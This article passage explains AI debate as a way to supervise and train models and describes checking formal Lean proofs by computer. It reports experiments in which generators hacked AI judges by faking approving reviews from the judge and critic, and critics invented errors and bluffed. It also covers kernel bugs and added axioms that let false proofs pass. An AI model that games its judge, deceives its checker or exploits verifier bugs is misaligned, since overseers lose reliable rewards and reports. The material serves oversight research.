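Carro and colleagues suggest, following Kenton and colleagues, that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far below them. This could explain why GPT-5.2 improved while the small open models and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It doesn't explain why people improved, since they were probably furthest behind the debaters. People may be more used to weighing opposing arguments than language models are, since the models have mostly been trained to answer questions directly. This is still a guess, because no experiment has yet varied the ability gap between judge and debaters in the same way for people and AI judges.

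The debaters in both of the larger 2026 studies had not been trained to win, so the results don't show how well the judges would resist judge hacking.

All of these studies also use questions whose answers somebody thinks they already know, but those answers can be wrong. In earlier work on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to mistakes in the problems and their tests. One problem asked for a series of dates as long as a given range, counting both ends. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten dates and the judge approved, but the correct answer according to the test was nine. An automated review found defects in 646 of the 1,140 problems.

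No subject experts checked the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote. One general belief they count as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which an expert might well dispute. If a statement is mislabeled, a judge who is persuaded by a good argument for the correct answer would be marked wrong.

Elasky and colleagues advise developers to test, before using debate, whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. The test requires an answer key, so for work that nobody can grade, such as some research plans or policy reports, a developer would have to measure the critic on easier work and assume that its advantage carries over.

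## Training models by debate

An untrained critic argues as instructed. Once its reward depends on the judge's verdict, training reinforces whatever sways the judge, and a false objection that persuades the judge is rewarded as much as a true one. The generator is also rewarded for swaying the judge. Debate relies on these two incentives checking each other, because a generator that misleads the judge gives the critic something to expose.

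When developers use debate to train models, the main measure of success is how often the generator's own answers are right, because they can discard the critic afterwards and use the generator alone.

### Earlier training experiments

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on the QuALITY reading comprehension questions, again hiding the story from the judge, an AI. They adapted direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, to debates with several turns. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half of the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose right answers.

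Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried a related method, the *prover-verifier game*. They trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect ones that would fool it. Over repeated rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Elasky and colleagues point out that these games are designed to produce reasoning that is easy to follow rather than conclusions that are true. Training the verifier also requires known correct answers.

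### Debate training on competition mathematics

The strongest evidence so far comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compared debate with ordinary training against an AI judge. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The problems resembled those of the AIME competition, and the team kept half of them for testing. One round of debate training works like this:

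1. The generator reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The generator's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

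A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both the generator and the critic. For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it, and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. The model learns only from that turn, so about half of the training is on writing solutions.

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. It solved 66.7% of the test problems itself. The generator started slightly below this level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The judge never saw the reference answers. The team used them to measure accuracy, and as the reward in one comparison run.

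| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Ground truth | 1 | 77.3% |

Training on the ground truth shows roughly how much the model could have gained from a perfect checker. Using one more decimal place than the table, debate recovered this share of the gap between the judge alone and the ground truth:

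(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% figure is even less certain because it depends on a single run with the ground truth.

### Why staying at the peak matters more

With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak. This difference matters more than the two points because the researchers needed an answer key to find the peaks. Someone training a model on work that nobody can mark would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop, and training the judge-only model for too long could lose far more than two points.

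To follow the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) / √(all accepted × all rejected × all right × all wrong)

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of these and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85% and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.58. If it accepts 20 of the wrong ones instead of 10, its accuracy falls only to 75%, but its MCC falls to 0.19. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily when it worked alone and stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

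The judge-only generator learned crude tricks, writing comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic and approved its own work. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day. The secretary always types the top letter, and by lunch has typed letter 8. In how many different orders might the secretary type the remaining letters? The generator assumed letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, so it counted only which of letters 1 to 7 might be left, which gives 2^7, or 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, and including these cases gives the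 correct answer, 704. The generator had also added made-up reviews in which both the critic and the judge found the logic sound, although this run had no critic. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

Such tricks spread easily because they work on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the judge-only generator's skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did in the ground-truth run. They suggest that a judge's blind spots are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect the model's behaviour on many others.

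The generator trained by debate did not develop these tricks, though it still took unjustified shortcuts. The critics' objections were often useful. In one debate, the generator calculated the minimum of an expression by assuming a certain sum could take its lowest conceivable value. The critic replied that this would leave an equation with only one real solution when it needed three positive ones. The judge worked through this objection and rejected the answer.

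Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why debate kept the judge reliable, or why accuracy levelled off below the level reached with the ground truth. They found that some other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. Asking the generator to write in short, numbered steps made accuracy peak lower and then fall more steeply.

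### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To make the judge depend more on the debaters, the team switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely have solved the problems on its own. The generator hacked this judge faster, with or without a critic. Adding a third turn, in which the generator answered the critique, kept the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with one critique. The extra turn did not help the normal judge.

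This gives some support to the idea that more rounds let a judge supervise a stronger model, although neither side argued well. The critic invented quotations and falsely said that the generator had misread the problem when facing the weakened judge, which was easily swayed. In its rebuttals, the generator used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, and the generator's first answers improved. The extra turn probably helped by letting the generator answer false objections.

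### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the generator to hide a subtle mistake in each solution and give a wrong final answer. It did so at first, sometimes so clumsily that its visible text included reminders to be wrong. Later in training it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a generator with normal instructions, probably because a right answer is usually easier to defend than a wrong one.

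The instruction also lost its effect with the judge alone, so this result doesn't depend on debate. Debate added the same protection as before, with a higher peak and a more reliable judge.

In another run with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to mislead by defending wrong answers and attacking right ones. Training did not correct this behaviour, and the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors that the judge believed. The generator's accuracy still improved about as much as when the critic had instructions to be honest. This was a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model told to deceive may stop more readily than one that learned to deceive during training.

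### The critic's advantage and the word limit

The main failure came from the critic, whose critiques kept getting longer in early experiments without a word limit. The judge tended to accept longer arguments, so the critic eventually won on almost every problem. Right and wrong answers then received nearly the same reward, which gave the generator little to learn from, and its accuracy collapsed.

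The remedy was to tell the critic its word limit and penalize it more the further it went over. The limit applied only to the text the judge saw, so the critic's private reasoning could be any length. All three limits gave similar results, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate.

With a limit of this kind, the critic may not be able to explain a subtle error in 100 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit could therefore let such errors through in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. According to the paper, debate training with current models and rules will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players.

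Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the generator has to prepare for every possible objection. They don't mind if the critic lies, and compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Only the generator's first answer is kept after training, and having to withstand harsh criticism should make that answer more convincing. They are less comfortable with how the critic behaved in practice, which included demanding a verdict in capital letters because of a "catastrophic" flaw.

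In most runs, the critic's instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received reward only when the generator lost. Critics with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

The team then trained the critic on ground truth, keeping the generator frozen, to find out whether the critic lacked the ability to do better. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It could therefore learn to recognise right answers, but struggled to pass this knowledge on to the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent from one vote to the next, or too unlikely to change its verdict.

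The question put to the judge probably made this harder. In the theory of debate, the judge only has to check one disputed step, but here it had to decide whether the final answer was correct. A solution with a flawed step can still end in the right number, so even after the critic has shown a flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to reach a verdict.

### An experiment where the critic misled the judge

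Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and drew more attention to the dangers. Their generator and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, their main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from MATH, an older collection of competition questions. The generator's accuracy rose more with debate than with the judge alone. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In the four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

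A generator can improve while its judge gets worse, because the generator learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose a right solution earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.5. If the critic's confident but unfounded objections lower these rewards to 0.5 and 0.1, the judge rejects half of the right solutions. Right solutions still earn 0.4 more than wrong ones, so the generator learns about as much as before.

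The two experiments therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, debate raised accuracy above what the judge alone achieved, and in both the critic tried to win by empty persuasion. What differs is how far this went, and several features of the set-ups could explain it:

- **Space for the critic.** Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens (word fragments) per turn, which is several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues allowed at most 150 words.
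- **Strength of the judge.** Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could reason at length and solve two thirds of the problems. When Kenton and colleagues weakened it, their critic also started to bluff successfully, so this difference probably matters a good deal.
- **Difficulty of the task.** Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems. They think this led Wells and colleagues to shorten its reasoning artificially, to leave room for improvement. Some of the gain may then have come from learning to work in less space.
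- **Damage to prevent.** Accuracy kept rising in the experiment by Wells and colleagues even with the judge alone. There was no collapse that debate could have prevented, so its main benefit in the other experiment couldn't appear.

Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Wells and colleagues also ran each method only once in their main comparison, using a single random seed.

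### Whether the critic needs training at all

Training a critic is expensive and creates an opportunity for hacking, so it would be useful to know whether a fixed critic is enough. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored every exchange. This came to more than 50,000 texts and about $500 per question.

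Picking the highest-scoring solution out of n random draws then imitates the effect of training against the judge. If the 50 solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance of picking the one with rank k is

(k/50)^n − ((k − 1)/50)^n

The best-scoring solution has a 2% chance of appearing in one draw and about an 18% chance of appearing in ten. Drawing several critiques and picking the most damaging one similarly imitates a trained critic.

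On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised their scores but lowered their accuracy, so judge hacking occurred even without training. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference on programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles or formal proofs in Lean. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

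One programming problem shows that a critique can persuade a judge with a wrong number. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The generator guessed a formula from one example. For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6, but the correct value is 5. A weak critique also calculated 6 and found no counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique said that the correct value was 4, and the judge's score fell to zero. The strong critique was right that the formula fails, but the judge evidently didn't check the value of 4.

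Arcadia Alignment's result seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where fixed critics performed no better than the judge alone in preliminary tests. But selecting from 50 existing solutions is much weaker than reinforcement learning. It can't produce a trick the model would almost never have tried, and because it treats each question separately, it can't reward one trick that works everywhere. DeepMind's judge-only generator learned such a trick when it began to impersonate the judge. So a fixed critic may be good enough until the generator learns to beat it.

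The sample is also small, with 28 questions in the main tests. The critics had no private reasoning, and they often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. Arcadia Alignment therefore leaves open whether a trained critic would help on harder questions or under stronger pressure.

All these experiments used tasks with known answers. Kenton and colleagues expect that on questions of taste or judgement, an AI judge will find it harder to tell a good argument from one that only sounds good. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such questions with small models as debaters and judge. A more powerful judge that takes no part in the training would replace the ground truth, so the test would depend on how reliable that judge is.

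## Checking formal proofs by computer

In the debate experiments, a long critique, an angry tone or an invented quotation could sway the judge. None of these affects a program that only compares each step of an argument with fixed logical rules. To use such a program, someone has to write the argument as a *formal proof*, in a language that leaves nothing to the reader's judgement. Most recent work uses Lean, a programming language that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. These two lines adapt an example from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

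```
theorem swap_parts (r s : Prop) : r ∧ s → s ∧ r :=
  fun ⟨hr, hs⟩ => ⟨hs, hr⟩
```

The first line is the theorem that, for any statements r and s, if r and s are both true, then s and r are both true. The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "r and s" is a pair containing a proof of r and a proof of s. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The function here takes the pair (hr, hs) and returns it in reverse order. Without the swap, the function would return a proof of r where the theorem requires a proof of s, and Lean would reject it.

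Longer proofs use shorthand and automatic search. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that a large program called the elaborator expands these into a minimal language, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the result step by step. If the elaborator expands a proof incorrectly, the kernel should reject the output. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean, so they rarely start from nothing.

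### Training on the kernel's verdicts

Developers can use Lean to run the Countdown loop on theorems. A person or a language model first translates each problem into a Lean statement. The generator then attempts proofs, and its reward depends on whether the kernel accepts them. After each round of training, the improved generator tries again on the problems it has not yet solved.

DeepSeek-R1's training on mathematics needed the correct final answers. The kernel can check a proof against the statement alone, so a generator can practise on problems nobody has solved, and it can also try to prove that a statement is false.

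A bad translation usually does little harm here, because it produces a different problem and the kernel still checks proofs of that problem correctly. It does harm when it makes the problem trivial. For example, if the translation assumes that some whole number has a square of 2, any conclusion follows from the contradiction, and the generator is rewarded for a trivial proof.

If a theorem is still too hard for the generator to prove, splitting it into smaller ones can give the generator something to learn from, since the kernel can check each separately.

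Google DeepMind's AlphaProof made this approach famous. It learned by reinforcement learning, using the results of Lean's proof checks as feedback where AlphaZero used wins and losses. According to a timeline by the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. A year later Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard using Lean. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof Nexus had proved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, without human help.

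General-purpose models have also written formal proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by dozens of agents running its model Claude. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. A year earlier, the mathematician Floris van Doorn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof took days or even weeks.

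Fermat's Last Theorem already had a human proof, so Claude was not solving an open problem. The strongest result so far is a new proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released in November 2026. Such results are better evidence about the checker than about the training loop, because a finished model's proof doesn't show how much the kernel's verdicts contributed to its training.

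### Why a longer proof is no harder to trust

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka reports that twelve referees reviewed it for four years and could only say that they were 99% sure. Hales then organised a formal proof, which took from 2003 to 2014.

Human referees get tired and skip steps that look routine, so their verdicts become less reliable as proofs get longer. A proof checker's kernel applies the same rules to every step. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a checker called con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations in Alpöge's proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

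A kernel checks every lemma, so it can catch the single false one that the random checks in the repaired debates would probably miss. Its false-positive rate also does not rise with harder theorems or cleverer arguments, whereas the rates for people and learned judges tend to.

Kernels sometimes fail to accept correct proofs, but these errors do little harm to a loop that relies on them. Five of the 175,187 files in Alpöge's proof hit one checker's step limit and passed only after Sutherland raised it.

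Formal proof is therefore the clearest route past human level in the harder sense, where no person can check the work. People still have to understand the theorem, and the method can fail in several other ways.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't check whether that statement is what the author meant. González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a Lean proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis and described it as free of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Five minutes later, a reader pointed to a line in the code that introduced a stub, or stand-in, for the zeta function. A theorem about a stub doesn't establish anything about the real function.

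The real hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function ζ, the inputs s for which ζ(s) = 0. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The statement excludes the negative even numbers because they are known zeros that would make it false. It also excludes s = 1 because the function has no finite value there, yet Lean requires a function to return something for every input.

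The formal statement is only a few short lines, so experts can inspect it thoroughly however long the proof is. It also helps if someone else has written the statement in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that included this one, so Alpöge and Claude could not choose a more convenient wording. Comparison programs can then confirm that the theorem in a huge body of code is exactly the agreed one, by matching the code against a short "challenge" file that contains the statement without a proof.

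When somebody proves a famous problem, readers often also need to check which version was proved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed after a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) reports that the result concerns fluids under a smooth outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, lists this version among four results that would qualify for the prize. The result does not settle whether a flow can blow up without an outside force.

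The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, is sharper. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of part of another Millennium problem, that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. In November the committee released the Lean code with a validation and an assessment, but not the 1,147-page document.

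Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only "weak existence". Roughly, this means that some limiting object exists, without a proof that it has the properties the theory needs. The official description of the prize problem excludes such a result unless the solver also proves further properties, such as the mass gap, a minimum energy for the theory's particles. Woit argues that OpenAI claimed more in its announcement than the theorem establishes, which a kernel cannot check. He does not claim that the kernel accepted a false proof.

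### Hidden assumptions

Every formal proof starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones, which are uncontroversial in ordinary mathematics. An author can add more, and a single false axiom is enough to prove anything.

A demonstration from September 2026 shows how easy it is to overlook such an addition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of Lean that seem to prove the theorem. The security company had found an error in how Lean extracts part of a text. When a program extracts one byte at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole original text. The false proof computes the same extraction both ways and derives that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Both Fermat's theorem and its negation follow from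 this contradiction.

The kernel had worked correctly, but the proof used the command `native_decide`, which adds an axiom that the compiled program's answer is right. Anyone can discover this by running `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Here it listed the three standard axioms and the one `native_decide` had added.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks authors to use only the standard axioms. It also asks whether the build includes the file with the main theorem, because Lean can't find errors in a file it never compiles.

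### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is itself a program and can contain mistakes. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, although it was invalid.

De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel rewrites certain complicated definitions into simpler ones before checking them. Some parts disappeared in the rewriting, so the kernel never checked them, and the disproof's false step was in those parts. Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour.

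More worryingly, nanoda, an independent kernel written by Chris Bailey in a different programming language, had also accepted the disproof. Nanoda did check the place that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let through exactly this kind of false step. Its developers had fixed the bug a week earlier, but the test used an older version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen the bug report.

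A second kernel adds most protection when its errors are unrelated to those of the first, but a generator that searches for mistakes in both can still get a false proof past them. Doing so would be judge hacking against the strictest kind of checker, and a loop that rewards accepted proofs would reinforce it. De Moura still considers a second kernel worthwhile, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, but users must keep both kernels up to date.

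Lean's developers have since made such attacks harder. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command runs them all. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking method, but the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still contain errors. The team therefore made a second version, con-ron, in Rust, a language that uses a different compiler.

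Claude wrote con-leche, a program that checks AI proofs, but people do not have to take Claude's word for it, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof of consistency. Anyone who distrusts both con-leche and the kernel can also run nanoda. The developers export the finished proof as plain data before checking it, so that harmful code in the original files can't interfere.

### When the code and the paper differ

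When an AI publishes a written proof together with Lean code, the written proof can be wrong even if Lean's kernel accepts the code, though readers may assume that the kernel has checked both. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factorises this expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to turn this argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled as a valid proof of the theorem.

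They found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the 166-page paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the fluid's pressure than the paper does, using a different argument.

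Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean code is therefore good evidence for the theorem, but the paper needs the same review as any other paper.

The study also argues that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because the text can be ambiguous. This argument applies to arbitrary texts, as in the dispute over Wentworth's example. A cooperative author can make the task much easier by linking each written lemma to its formal version, and AI can also help compare the two versions. Once the researchers had named the lemma they were worried about, GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative in less than four minutes.

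Such differences do no harm in a loop that trains only on Lean proofs. They matter if a developer uses the kernel's result to grade the written argument, because training would then reward mistakes like the wrong factorisation. They also matter to readers of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that about 45% of them came with some Lean code. Three papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Buzzard warns that in many cases nobody has yet done the tests needed to trust the code.

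### The Riemann Hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard's post, Alpöge announced his proof in a four-page note accompanied by about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four questions that Buzzard had set out for such claims. The statement, which the Lean FRO endorsed, expresses full confidence in the proof.

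| Buzzard's question | How people checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement correct? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition | It is the Riemann Hypothesis |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors in 175,187 modules |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's definition | Exact match |
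| Is the proof valid? | Several kernels checked it | Accepted |

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed log of his own checks, which he ran with the help of Claude Code. The theorem depends only on the three standard axioms. Alpöge's code uses a version of Lean that still had the error in splitting text, but the proof could not have relied on that error, because exploiting it would have added a fourth axiom to the ones the theorem depends on.

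The joint statement names both the official kernel and con-ron among the programs that accepted the exported proof, but Sutherland's log showed neither accepting it when he updated it on the evening of 20 November. The official kernel had accepted every module separately but was still working through the export, and his copy of con-ron could not check the proof because it didn't support one type of definition. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the official kernel's run in his log as still unfinished on 22 November. Other people may have completed these checks. The discrepancy matters little, because nanoda and a newer version of con-leche had both accepted the full export.

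The Clay Mathematics Institute has not recognised the result. It still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The code also proves the corresponding hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not the broader versions.

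Claude had human help with the proof. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge guided Claude towards the right approach and that Claude surprised him towards the end. He later admitted that the code is "full of garbage" and said his claim of a 250,000-page proof was a joke. The messy code makes the proof harder to read but doesn't change the result of the kernels' checks.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

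A kernel accepts or rejects a proof but doesn't explain the idea behind it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that extracting any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof had been very difficult. The mathematicians in the report still believe that the proof is correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting his argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

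Even before AI proofs, people could verify a proof without fully understanding it. In 2020, Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked for help checking one of his own theorems because he still had doubts about the proof. A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof in Lean. According to a presentation by the Lean FRO (2026), they did this without fully understanding the proof, using Lean as a guide.

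People can work out a proof's ideas from its code. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of Alpöge's methods. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and traces most of the difficulty to one estimate about sums over prime numbers. If that estimate holds, the rest follows by well-understood steps, which a kernel has checked separately. Mathematicians can use this breakdown to see where to look for the new idea, but it doesn't explain why the estimate is true.

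People seem to learn from some AI results faster than others. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to a conjecture in geometry that had been open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the counterexample's main technique a week later and disproved another major conjecture. In the longer term, according to the same article, Terence Tao expects proofs to arrive faster than people can review and absorb them, and Timothy Gowers fears that the literature will grow enormously while no human community really understands it.

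An AI system can keep learning to prove theorems even if people don't understand the results, because its reward depends only on whether the proofs are valid. But people need to understand the results to decide which theorems are worth proving and to judge whether a new formal definition captures the intended idea. If their understanding falls behind, they may lose the ability to check definitions, the one part of the checking that the kernel doesn't cover.

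### Questions without a formal statement

A problem can enter this loop only if someone can state it in Lean. For a long time, that excluded much of mathematics, because the necessary definitions were missing. AI is quickly supplying them. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields, into some 16 million lines of Lean.

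The method also works for software whose task has an exact description. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, into Lean and proved that the new code is correct for every possible input.

Even for software, the description may leave something out. For example, a compression program should always return the original file when it unpacks a packed one, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets this requirement and saves no space. A generator rewarded only for proving that its program meets this requirement could learn to write such a program, and every kernel would accept the proof. Developers can add requirements about size and speed, but only if they think of them.

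Formal proofs settle much less when a question is about the world or about human values. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. In the review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, Lean could check the statistics. But the judgement that one study's method was too flawed to include would have to enter the proof as an axiom, and a person or another kind of checker would have to decide whether to accept it.

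## Training an AI to check proofs written in ordinary language

Mathematicians still write most proofs in ordinary language mixed with formulas, and a kernel can't check proofs in that form. A training loop that uses these proofs needs a checker that can follow the argument.

Wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer, so comparing the final answer with a key, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, is not enough. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 16/62 into 1/2. A reward for final answers would reinforce the method whenever it happened to work. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a panel of AI models looked for errors in one model's 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME competition. The panel flagged 97% of the solutions with wrong final answers and about a third of those with right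 ones. No person confirmed these flags, so the true share of flawed solutions may be lower.

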